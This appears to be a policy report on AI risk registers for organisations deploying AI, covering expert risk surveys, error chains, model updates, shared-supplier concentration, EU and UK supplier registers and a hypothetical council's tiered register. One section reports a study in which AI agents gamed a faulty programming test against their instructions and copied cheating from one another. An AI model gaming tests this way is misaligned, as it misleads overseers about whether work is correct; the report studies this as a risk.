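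The experts considered 24 types of risk but gave likelihoods only for those they knew about. They had to assume "business as usual", meaning that organisations and governments would take no further measures specific to AI. MIT FutureTech reproduces the question they answered, which was how likely each of five levels of harm was to result from the named risk over the five years from 2025 to 2030. Each expert divided 100 points among the levels. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

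On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. They also answered for a second scenario, in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
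| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyber attacks and weapons | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

These numbers are very high, but there are several reasons to treat them cautiously. The team invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and only 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered or came through professional networks. People who are worried about AI may be more likely to take part. About 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, and between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

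The participants were also specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge earlier research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters did. They argue that their results are broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but a risk estimated at 10% could still be 1% within that margin.

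The definition of catastrophe also makes the estimates hard to compare. Experts had to score the worst kind of harm they thought possible, and $100 billion in losses is a much lower bar than a million deaths, so two people who both answered 10% may have had very different events in mind. The scale also did not cover losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, because the team raised the threshold after a pilot.

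Even the count of 18 is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a slightly different panel might have put it below the threshold. Saeri and colleagues describe the averages as expert belief, not measured frequencies.

A deployer can't convert these figures into a risk for its own system, because they cover harm from AI worldwide. They are also based on a scale designed for disasters. If a council's software wrongly denied 300 households $2,000 each, the $600,000 loss would count as "minor".

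The rest of the survey is more useful to deployers. The experts rated healthcare as highly vulnerable to loss of privacy, discrimination and excessive reliance on AI, so a hospital might investigate those first. They assigned the main responsibility for most risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Most deployers cannot study a model as closely as its developer can, which is a good reason to make developers and regulators supply some of the figures.

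### How to estimate the risk of one system

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a more systematic method, adapted from nuclear power and aerospace. Nuclear engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how likely each one is. For AI, the assessor does roughly the following:

1. Collect information about the system, including its specification, its behaviour and the views of experts.
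2. Go through its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and the actions its surroundings allow, looking for hazards that a list of familiar risks would leave out.
3. Trace the chain of events from each hazard to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm.
4. Use these chains to decide what to test, then correct them with the test results and any experience of similar systems.
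5. Break complicated scenarios into parts and put the likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, with reference examples as a guide.
6. Write down the evidence, assumptions and reasoning, and reconcile the estimate with other findings.
7. Combine the estimates in a report card, which managers can compare with the level of risk they are willing to accept.

An invented example shows why it helps to trace the chain from AI error to harm. A hospital receives 10,000 urgent referral letters a year and uses AI to sort them. The system wrongly marks 1% of them as routine. A nurse who checks its work misses a tenth of those mistakes, and half of the resulting delays harm the patient. The hospital should therefore expect these mistakes to harm about five patients a year (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5).

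Each number in the chain points to a possible safeguard, such as a better model, more careful checks or a faster way for patients to query a delay. The chain also exposes a questionable assumption, that the nurse will miss only a tenth of the mistakes. Badly written letters that confuse the software may confuse her too, and she would then miss more.

Broad bands reflect how little the assessor knows, but two risks in the same band can differ almost tenfold, and the risk matrix has a similar problem. Wisakanto and colleagues designed their workbook for developers, evaluators and regulators. A small council probably could not do the work it requires for every system, but it could trace the chain for its two or three most serious hazards.

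A council could pay a consultant to do this. The Cabinet Office lets emergency responders take outside advice on risk, but reminds them that they will understand the assessment better if they do the work themselves. The same is probably true of AI, especially for the parts of the chain that depend on staff.

### Why a new model dates the estimate

Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power network from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and cables. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like these. A new release or further training can also change how the model makes decisions, so its past failure rate may no longer apply.

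Frequent model updates are a serious problem for testing, because it takes many cases to show that an error rate is low. If a hospital checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. At 10,000 cases a year, that still allows for almost 100 mistakes. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake, which would take ten months at 300 cases a month. If the developer replaces the model in the sixth month, the hospital can't be sure that the earlier results still apply.

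A better model can increase the harm. Suppose the new version in the referral example makes half as many mistakes, but the nurse comes to trust it and now misses 40% of them. The expected number of harmed patients rises from five a year to ten. The developer could truthfully announce that the model had improved, and the hospital would discover the problem only by checking its own staff's work.

The UK government assesses malicious threats over a shorter period than other risks because they can change much more quickly. Estimates of how likely an AI system is to fail may similarly need review after every major update. A deployer could test each new version on a fixed set of difficult cases before using it, which is cheap but won't reveal entirely new kinds of failure. It could also ask for a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates and lets the deployer stay on the old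 version while testing the new one.

### What a deployer could withhold

Some secrecy is reasonable. A bank should not publish the exact point at which its fraud software flags a payment, because criminals would stay just below it. A hospital should not describe an unrepaired weakness in enough detail for someone to exploit it. Developers also have a fair claim to keep confidential designs and prices out of their customers' registers. A deployer may need to merge very small groups in its results so that nobody can identify a patient.

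It is much harder to justify hiding what a system decides, how many people it affects, how often it is wrong and whether a human checks the result. Other buyers need to know the error rate, and if publishing it hurt the developer's sales, the errors would be the cause. UK responders can already publish some commercially sensitive information when the public interest outweighs the company's interest, and a rule for AI could include the same test.

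A deployer could therefore keep two versions of its register, a full one for the regulator and a summary for the public. The national risk assessment already works this way. The full version could also go to other organisations that face the same danger. Regulation 18 of the 2005 Regulations requires Category 1 responders to consider whether to pass information about a risk to other responders that the risk would seriously obstruct. A hospital that found a fault in its referral software could similarly warn other hospitals with the same product, even before it was safe to tell the public.

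### Does redaction remove what matters most?

One objection is that the entries a deployer most wants to hide will often be the most serious. ProtectUK's *ACT for Local Authorities* (2026), counter-terrorism guidance for councils, supports this. It says the classified version of the national assessment has more risks and richer detail, "making it the stronger basis for planning". The public register also leaves out some highly sensitive areas, according to its guide. Readers of the public version can't tell how high the missing risks would rank.

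Deployers would have an extra temptation to withhold entries, because they could easily describe an embarrassing risk as a sensitive one. An outsider could not tell whether a blank entry concealed a security flaw or evidence of discrimination. This is less of a problem if the regulator reads the full register and can order changes, but New York's experience with hiring audits suggests that this cannot be taken for granted.

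To limit the damage from withholding entries, deployers could publish how many they had withheld in each tier, with the reason for each and a date for reconsidering it. The regulator could approve the redactions in the highest tier. Deployers could also disclose the harm an attack could cause without disclosing the method, for example by stating that someone could make a system reveal patient records but not how. They could publish the method once they had fixed the weakness.

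The full registers would need protection, since a list of weaknesses at hundreds of organisations would be very attractive to attackers. The regulator could reduce that danger by inspecting the most sensitive entries at the deployer's premises instead of keeping copies. But that would make it harder for the regulator to compare deployers and notice that several had reported the same fault.

Whether to publish suppliers' names is the hardest decision. Publishing them would show attackers which products to study, but without them nobody outside the regulator could see that forty hospitals depended on the same software.

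## How can accurate registers hide a concentrated risk?

A register can hide a concentrated risk even if every entry is correct. An average error rate can look low while the system fails one small group very often. A deployer's estimate of its own risk also doesn't show whether a thousand other deployers would fail on the same day. A deployer can usually find such a group in its own records, but somebody has to combine many deployers' records to find a shared weakness. Financial supervisors in the EU already combine banks' lists of technology suppliers for this purpose.

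### When an average hides a group

Suppose a council uses AI to decide 10,000 applications for housing support a year. For 9,500 of the applicants, the system is wrong 1% of the time. The other 500 recently left care or arrived from abroad, so their records look unusual, and the system is wrong about them 20% of the time. It makes 95 mistakes in the large group and 100 in the small one, an overall error rate of 1.95%. The council could truthfully publish a rate of about 2%, although the rate for the small group is ten times that.

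An update could raise the error rate for the small group while lowering the published average. If the rate halved to 0.5% for most applicants and rose to 25% for the small group, the average would fall to about 1.7%.

Random checks might not reveal the problem either. In a random sample of 300 applications, about 15 would come from the small group, and staff might find three mistakes among them. That result is consistent with a true error rate anywhere between about 4% and 48%, so a manager could reasonably attribute it to chance. To get a more precise estimate, staff would first have to suspect that this group was worth checking separately. If they then checked 300 of its applications and found 60 mistakes, they would know that the rate was probably between 16% and 25%.

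*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found a similar pattern in commercial software that classified people as male or female from photographs. Microsoft's product was wrong for 6.3% of the faces tested. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but was wrong for 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test faces, and a customer with a smaller share of them in its photographs would probably have seen an even lower overall error rate.

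Separate error rates for each group can still miss the harm if they measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied software that an American hospital used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost, about equally well for Black and white patients. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Among patients with scores high enough to qualify automatically, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of that group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

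A register entry on how well the software predicted costs could have been accurate, complete and broken down by race without showing any of this. The researchers found the problem because they had medical records and could compare the scores with how ill patients were.

### When many deployers share one model

Sharing creates a different problem. In an invented example, each of 1,000 deployers has a 1% chance each year of a failure that harms 100 people.

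If the failures are independent, the average number of failures is 1,000 × 0.01, or 10 a year, harming 1,000 people in total. The variance is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 9.9, so the standard deviation is about 3.15 failures, or 315 people. Most years will therefore be fairly similar, and more than 2,000 people will be harmed in fewer than one year in 500.

Now suppose that all 1,000 deployers use the same model and can only fail together. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year the failure harms 100,000 people, so the average is still 1,000 people harmed a year.

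| | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Each deployer's register entry | 1% chance of harming 100 people | 1% chance of harming 100 people |
| Average number harmed each year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | About 315 | About 9,950 |
| Chance of a year with no harm | About 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of 100,000 harmed at once | Practically zero | 1% |

Every deployer's entry is the same in both cases, as are its rating on any risk matrix and the total across all entries. To tell the cases apart, a reader would need to know which model each deployer uses.

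The shared model would probably also have the better safety record. After ten years, there is a 90% chance that it has never failed anywhere, while independent systems would have failed about 100 times. Those failures would harm people, but other deployers could learn from them and prepare. Users of the shared model may get no warning before it fails for all of them.

Even if the average harm is the same, concentration matters when help is limited. A council that must recheck 100 wrong decisions can borrow staff from its neighbours, unless they are rechecking their own. A failure that harms 100 people at one deployer would often fall below the legal threshold for an emergency, while one that harms 100,000 people across the country could easily exceed it. No single deployer has a reason to plan for the larger event, because its own share of the harm is only 100 people.

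Deployers still have good reasons to share a model. A large developer may afford much better testing, and it can fix a fault once for everyone. If the shared model in the example had a 0.5% chance of failing instead of 1%, the average harm would halve to 500 people a year. A government might reasonably accept a small chance of a national failure in return for less harm on average, but it can't make that choice deliberately unless it knows that the deployers share a model.

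Splitting the deployers between suppliers reduces the harm that one model's failure can cause. If four models each served 250 deployers, a single failure would harm 25,000 people, and the chance of at least one such failure each year would be about 4%. All four would fail in the same year only about once in 100 million years if their failures were independent, which is doubtful.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

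Economists and computer scientists call the widespread use of one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after fields planted with a single crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or make its own, less accurate judgement. The algorithm can be the better choice for each firm, yet the firms may hire worse people overall if they all use it. This is because a firm that chooses later gains from an independent judgement of the remaining applicants, which a shared algorithm can't provide. Monoculture can therefore do damage even when the algorithm works as intended.

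Rejected applicants may bear much of the harm. Suppose three employers each wrongly turn away 10% of the same 10,000 suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three will reject about 10 people. If they use identical software, all three will reject the same 1,000. Each employer's error rate is 10% either way, so a register of average errors would not distinguish people rejected by one employer from people shut out of a whole line of work.

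*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposes measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. In the example, that is 10% divided by 0.1%, or 100. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed more of the same people. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task. A list of which deployers use which model would therefore show where to look for shared failures, but someone would still have to measure them.

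*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on how much total welfare a hiring market can lose when firms follow shared advice, and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave in markets of this kind. It leaves several other models of monoculture for later work. The limit applies only to total welfare, so a few people could lose a great deal even if the market lost very little overall.

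Different models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. A council that switched to a rival developer's more accurate model might therefore get less variety than it expected.

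Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. The measure also covers only cases in which both models were wrong, so it doesn't measure the chance that two suppliers will fail together. It is better evidence that several systems will make mistakes on the same unusual applicants than that they will break down on the same day.

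Shared errors also weaken the popular safeguard of having one model check another's work. Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of cases, and the checker misses 10% of errors in tests that use ordinary ones. The deployer might expect 0.2% of decisions to be wrong after checking. But if the two models tend to misunderstand the same cases and the checker misses 60% of the system's real mistakes, the true figure is 1.2%, six times as high.

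### When bad behaviour spreads between agents

AI agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test. They could respond honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

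In one experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of members' work, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A deployer that had tested the model only on solo work could have correctly recorded a low rate of cheating, then put the same model into a team where nearly every agent cheated.

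Small changes in the set-up had large effects. When the instructions included a sentence explaining that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone with an empty record cheated. Only 4 of 68 agents cheated when they worked in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. A deployer is very unlikely to update its risk register after adding a sentence like that.

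Catching the cheats was only a partial safeguard. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, so a register could have described the reviewer as over 99% effective. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record copied it, although the record nearly always labelled the cheat as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment without a warning, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut this number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2.

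Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of contagion than the team experiments, in which Vaid controlled what each agent saw. But contagion had limits. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule, and one of the models, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

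Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the percentages may be very different in a benefits office. The agents also worked within one team or network. Agents at two different councils would not pass on a cheat in this way if they never saw each other's work, though they might if both councils used the same library of past solutions.

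### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world. Its software was designed for 20 pieces of information in a certain kind of file, but the update supplied 21, and this mismatch made Windows computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers that had already crashed had to be repaired by hand.

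Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and many GP surgeries in England lost access to patient records and appointment bookings. Parametrix, an insurance company, estimated the direct losses of the largest US companies at $5.4 billion.

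These organisations had installed the software to protect against cyber attacks. A hospital could correctly have listed it as a safeguard in its risk register and lowered its rating for cyber risk. But the software also exposed the hospital to a failure it would share with thousands of other organisations. AI systems that monitor other AI systems could create the same problem if most deployers buy them from one company.

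Caution by individual customers would not have helped much. Some had chosen to run an older version of the software so that others would discover any faults first, but the faulty file still reached them because that setting did not apply to this type of update. Similarly, a deployer that records which version of an AI model it uses could wrongly assume that the system has not changed, if the developer can change its instructions or filters without changing the version number.

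### How EU supervisors find shared suppliers

Financial regulation provides the best evidence that registers can reveal this kind of concentration. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communication technology.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets the format. Firms must fill in a series of linked tables, which include:

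- an official identification code for the firm and for each supplier, and the supplier's ultimate parent company;
- the type of service, and which of the firm's functions depend on it;
- the yearly cost of the contract;
- the supplier's rank in the supply chain;
- for services that support critical or important functions, how easily the firm could replace the supplier, the date of the last audit, and whether losing the service would have a low, medium or high impact.

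One bank might list its supplier as Microsoft, another as Azure, and a third under the name of an Irish subsidiary. A person could work out that these names belong together, but a computer comparing thousands of registers needs a common identification code.

The rank shows dependence on suppliers that a firm does not deal with directly. Suppose one bank buys payment software from company X, another buys fraud detection from company Z, and both products run on company Y's cloud. Each bank gives its direct supplier rank 1 and Y, the subcontractor, rank 2. Neither bank's register shows that the other bank also depends on Y. A supervisor with both registers can find the two banks by searching for Y's code. To limit the work, firms only have to list subcontractors that effectively underpin critical or important functions.

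Identification codes are easier to combine across registers than impact ratings, because a code means the same thing in every register. Each firm must explain in a separate table what it means by a low, medium or high impact, so one bank's "high" may be another's "medium". An AI register could therefore help supervisors find shared models even if deployers disagreed about how to score risk.

The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they collected the data, then worked with national authorities to assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Suppliers judged critical could respond before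 the final decision.

The authorities designated 19 suppliers on 18 November 2025. The National Technology News article *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* names Amazon Web Services and Bloomberg among them. A list from PwC Legal also includes the software company SAP, the data centre operator Equinix and Deutsche Telekom. Designation lets the authorities oversee a supplier directly. They can inspect it, make recommendations, require plans to fix problems and, if necessary, use coercive measures.

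Shared suppliers would be much harder to find from Community Risk Registers, which have no common format and don't have to name suppliers. The EU's scheme also suggests that deployers could report their suppliers' names to a supervisor without publishing them all. Financial firms give their full registers to supervisors, who publish only the list of critical suppliers. Attackers can't use that list to look up each bank's systems, but the public can still find out which companies the financial system depends on.

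### Does the EU's list make finance safer?

It is too early to tell whether designation has reduced failures, but there is better evidence that supervisors are looking at a real problem. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) attributes a third of ICT failures to third parties, based on the first annual analysis of incidents under DORA. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* puts the share at about one in five for cyber incidents at euro area banks. The figures cover different kinds of incident, and neither shows how often one supplier's failure hit several firms at once.

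The list can also miss important suppliers. On the day it came out, a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, took many websites offline. Cloudflare was not one of the 19 companies on the list. It may not have met the criteria, which concern only the financial sector, but many organisations discovered that day how much they depended on it.

Finding a concentration does not remove it either. Supervisors can make a cloud company test its backups more thoroughly, but they cannot easily create another cloud company of the same size. In the invented example, oversight might lower the 1% chance of failure, but a failure would still harm 100,000 people. That number would fall only if deployers could switch to another system, or at least carry on without AI for a few days.

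### The UK's critical third parties

The UK has a similar regime for "critical third parties", but it began designating suppliers before its standard register was ready. The Treasury named four cloud companies in July 2026: Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, reported the second round on 17 November, which added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 and brought the total to nine.

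| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury, usually on regulators' recommendations |
| Designations | 19 in November 2025 | 4 in July 2026 and 5 in November 2026 |
| What firms register | All direct technology suppliers, and subcontractors that underpin critical functions | Suppliers of any kind that the firm judges material |
| Standard register | In use before the first designations | Starts on 18 March 2027 |

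HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) explains that a supplier qualifies for designation if its failure could affect the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury gathered evidence from the companies before it decided, but banks' use of Amazon's cloud was easy to identify without a national database. A register should be more useful for finding a small, unnoticed company that dozens of banks depend on.

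According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, regulators can gather information from these suppliers, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. This oversight covers only the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector. Banks remain responsible for checking their own suppliers and planning for failures, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The Treasury has explained that designation implies no judgement about the quality of a supplier's service, though a bank might otherwise treat it as a seal of approval.

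The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026) sets out the new UK register, which firms will submit every year. Firms must also notify regulators before they enter or significantly change a material arrangement. The templates largely follow the EU's, including the ranking of suppliers. Three respondents to the consultation opposed the ranking, but the regulator kept it because it helps find "critical nodes" in the supply chain.

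Some firms also doubted that the benefits would outweigh the costs, and pointed out that complying with DORA had cost much more than the UK regulator's estimate for its own rules. The regulator removed some questions and exempted credit unions with less than £50 million in assets. The exemption is proportionate, since a small credit union's failure is unlikely to threaten the financial system. But exempting firms by size could hide a supplier that serves hundreds of small ones. An AI register that exempted small councils or GP surgeries would have the same problem.

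### What a supplier register would miss in AI

None of the nine UK designations is for a company that mainly develops AI models, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell access to such models. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated. Its chair, Meg Hillier, welcomed the first four designations in July and suggested that the government might eventually need to consider specific AI firms. According to a review for the Financial Conduct Authority, also described by HSF Kramer, much of finance's critical infrastructure is expected to run on AI by 2030, and concentration among model providers could become a more important source of risk.

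The EU's format would capture some of this. If a bank's fraud software relies on another company's model, which runs on a third company's cloud, the bank could rank the software, model and cloud suppliers 1, 2 and 3. But the standard codes identify companies, not models. Two banks that use the same developer might depend on different models that fail in different ways, and a developer could replace a model without changing the contract.

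Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. A thousand deployers could use the same one without any of them having a contract with its developer, so a register of contracts would not show that they share a model. Models from unrelated companies can also share errors. To find these, supervisors would have to run the same difficult cases through several systems and see whether the same people lose out each time.

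Outside finance, nobody in the UK combines deployers' records in this way. In April 2026, Berry announced in *Calling for changes to the national risk register* that she and three other MPs had asked for the risks from the UK's lack of digital sovereignty to be added to the National Risk Register (Berry, 2026). Such an entry could draw attention to the country's dependence on foreign technology companies. But a hospital would not learn from it that forty others use the same referral software, because the government would first have to ask each hospital what it uses.

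## What would a tiered register look like for one AI deployer?

In a tiered register, a deployer would write an entry for each use of AI and assign it a tier, which would determine the safeguards. For example, Westmere, a hypothetical English council, uses AI to answer residents' questions, write up social workers' visits and rank adult social care referrals by urgency. If Westmere scored its own risks, the register would mostly catch honest oversights. Minimum tiers set in law would stop the council from choosing a convenient score, and a central body could find faults that Westmere shares with other councils. Even then, the register would probably miss mistakes that both the AI and staff make.

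### What real councils have found

Several councils already use chatbots to answer questions. The Local Government Association's *Bradford Council* describes Annie, an assistant for adult social care that uses only material the council has approved. If someone asks more than four questions, Annie refers them to staff, with a code that lets staff pick up the conversation. Monitoring software flags signs of abuse or neglect. It had found no such cases, but it had identified residents without food or electricity, and the council sent food parcels.

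About 74% of Annie's users are satisfied, and Technology Record's *Westminster City Council resolves almost 90 per cent of queries* reports that Westminster's chatbot dealt with 89.5% of 33,400 queries without staff. Neither figure shows how many answers were right, and a carer who is wrongly told she can't get help may simply go away.

Software that writes up visits is more common. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found that 85 local authorities use AI transcription in social care, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the charity CARE. In a Swindon pilot, the time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026).

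There is much less evidence on errors. CARE mentions reports that official records contained false warnings of suicidal thoughts. The institute interviewed 39 social workers from 17 authorities and found that councils evaluate the tools more for efficiency than for their effect on people who receive care, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*.

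The choice of model can matter a great deal. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) swapped the gender in the care records of 617 older people in London and had several models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's, while Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*, it is unclear which models councils use.

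The best published test of ranking comes from Essex County Council's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The council built a model from about 45,000 requests for support over three years, to sort new ones into "urgent" and "no further action". The model found 88% of the urgent cases and was right 82% of the time overall. The council did not intend to deploy it. The council told the committee that it had checked whether accuracy varied between groups, such as ethnic groups, but the minutes don't include the result, and someone has asked in a margin comment what it was.

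Other councils have gone further. Derby has built an algorithm that recommends what care to offer, including whether older residents should go into a care home, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Council uses AI to help determine care offered to elderly residents*. UKAuthority's *Richmond and Wandsworth test new uses for generative AI* describes a pilot in which an AI phoned people on a waiting list for occupational therapy to work out who needed help soonest. The AI got the necessary information in 74% of calls. People who struggle on the phone may have been overrepresented in the other 26%, and may have included some of those who most needed help.

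### Westmere's three entries

All the figures in Westmere's register are invented, although the error rates for ranking match those in Essex.

| | Answering questions | Writing up visits | Ranking referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly volume | 30,000 questions | 3,000 assessments | 6,000 referrals, of which 600 are urgent |
| What could go wrong | It wrongly tells someone that they don't qualify for help | It invents, omits or plays down a need | It puts an urgent referral low on the list |
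| Who it could hurt | People with unusual circumstances or little English | People whose care depends on the record, perhaps women most | Adults in danger, especially if the referral is short or vague |
| Likelihood and source | 3% of answers (staff found 9 in 300) | 2% of drafts have a serious error (staff found 6 in 300) | 12% of urgent cases (test on three years of past referrals) |
| Impact | Usually minor, but serious if someone gives up | Moderate to serious | Serious, possibly fatal |
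| Tier | Low | Medium | High |
| Safeguards | Low-tier set, plus handover to staff after four questions | Medium-tier set | High-tier set |
| Responsible officer | Head of customer services | Principal social worker | Director of adult social services |
| Supplier and model | Supplier A, model P, version 4 | Supplier B, model P, version 4 | Supplier C, model Q, version 2 |
| Next review | December 2027 | June 2027 | March 2027 |
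| Earlier review if | The model changes or complaints double | The model changes or the tool starts to suggest conclusions | The model changes, or the tool misses one group twice as often as average |

The likelihoods are less certain than they look. A 2% error rate would mean 60 seriously wrong drafts a year, but six errors in a sample of 300 are consistent with about 20 to 130 a year. Westmere should publish the sample size along with the rate.

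Complaints are a source of warnings that takes little effort to use. In Australia, HelloCare's *Help calls surge 50 per cent amid AI aged care assessment backlash* (2026) reported a jump in calls to advocacy services after the government introduced a new assessment tool for home support, amid a dispute over whether algorithms were overriding clinical judgement. A jump like that is a good reason to check a tool, though it doesn't prove that the tool is wrong.

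Councils already record some of this information. Barnet Council's published record of its website chatbot lists two suppliers and a responsible officer. Leeds City Council has disclosed that its money advice chatbot uses AWS Bedrock. Bedrock offers models from several developers, so a register would also need to list the model.

Councils can also use a template to assess AI in adult social care. *Welcome to the AI Adult Social Care Risk Register*, written for NW ADASS, the north-west branch of the directors' association, describes four levels of risk in 11 categories. It is a sensible starting point, but it has no numerical likelihoods, and its categories include the council's reputation and budget as well as people's safety. Westmere's public register leaves out harm to the council itself, because a budget overrun and a missed case of neglect shouldn't receive the same rating.

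### What each tier requires

| Tier | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Low | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, offer them a person instead, and check a sample of outputs every year |
| Medium | Also have staff correct and sign every output before anyone relies on it |
| High | Also test for errors by group before first use and every three months, have a person judge every case before seeing the AI's ranking, and rehearse a return to manual work twice a year |
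| Very high | Do not use the system |

The tier depends on how Westmere uses the software. Ranking referrals that staff will read anyway is a high-tier use. If Westmere let the same software close the referrals it marked "no further action", the software would close 72 urgent cases a year without anyone reading them. That would be a very high-tier use, and the register would forbid it.

The rule on human review has to be this specific. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports that councils and suppliers widely support having a human in the loop but want to know what meaningful review looks like in a busy office. *Scribe and Prejudice* (Rowley) quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers' views of transcription tools vary a lot, which makes their checking inconsistent.

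Staff's mistakes are more independent of the tool's when they read the referral before seeing its ranking. If staff also missed 12% of urgent cases and the two sets of mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only about 9 of the 600 urgent cases. The real number would be higher, because a vague referral can mislead both. But if staff saw the ranking first and usually accepted it, the number could be close to 72.

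The tool would also raise many false alarms. At 82% accuracy, it would misclassify 1,080 of the 6,000 referrals, and 1,008 of those would be routine cases marked urgent. Only about a third of its "urgent" list would be urgent, so staff might start to ignore it.

This safeguard removes much of the reason to buy the tool. If someone must read every referral, the software saves little reading time and is mainly useful as a second opinion, which Westmere might reasonably decide isn't worth the money.

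Testing by group could prevent more harm. In Essex, the model's predictions depended largely on what people had written in the referral form. Suppose relatives write 60 of Westmere's 600 urgent referrals and leave out details that a doctor would include. If the tool finds 70% of those 60 and 90% of the other 540, it still finds 88% overall.

A quarterly check would include only about 15 of these people, too few to reveal the problem reliably. But the three years of past referrals would include about 180, so Westmere could find the problem before using the tool on anyone and have staff rank relatives' referrals by hand.

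To rank referrals by hand, Westmere could use a form like Derbyshire County Council's *Prioritisation Tool Introduction, Principles and Guidance* (2023), which helps staff decide which new referrals to deal with first. Westmere also needs to know whether its current staff can rank every referral this way, since it gets about 24 per working day.

### If Westmere scores itself

In the simplest design, Westmere chooses its own tiers and publishes the entries. This would probably catch some carelessness. An officer who has to give the source of a likelihood estimate may realise that nobody has measured it, and a carers' group that reads the entry might point out people it has left out.

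But Westmere could easily put its ranking tool in the medium tier, on the grounds that a senior social worker signs off every decision. The NW ADASS template almost encourages this, because its description of a moderate risk of bias includes telling people that humans make all care decisions. Telling people this does not reduce the bias.

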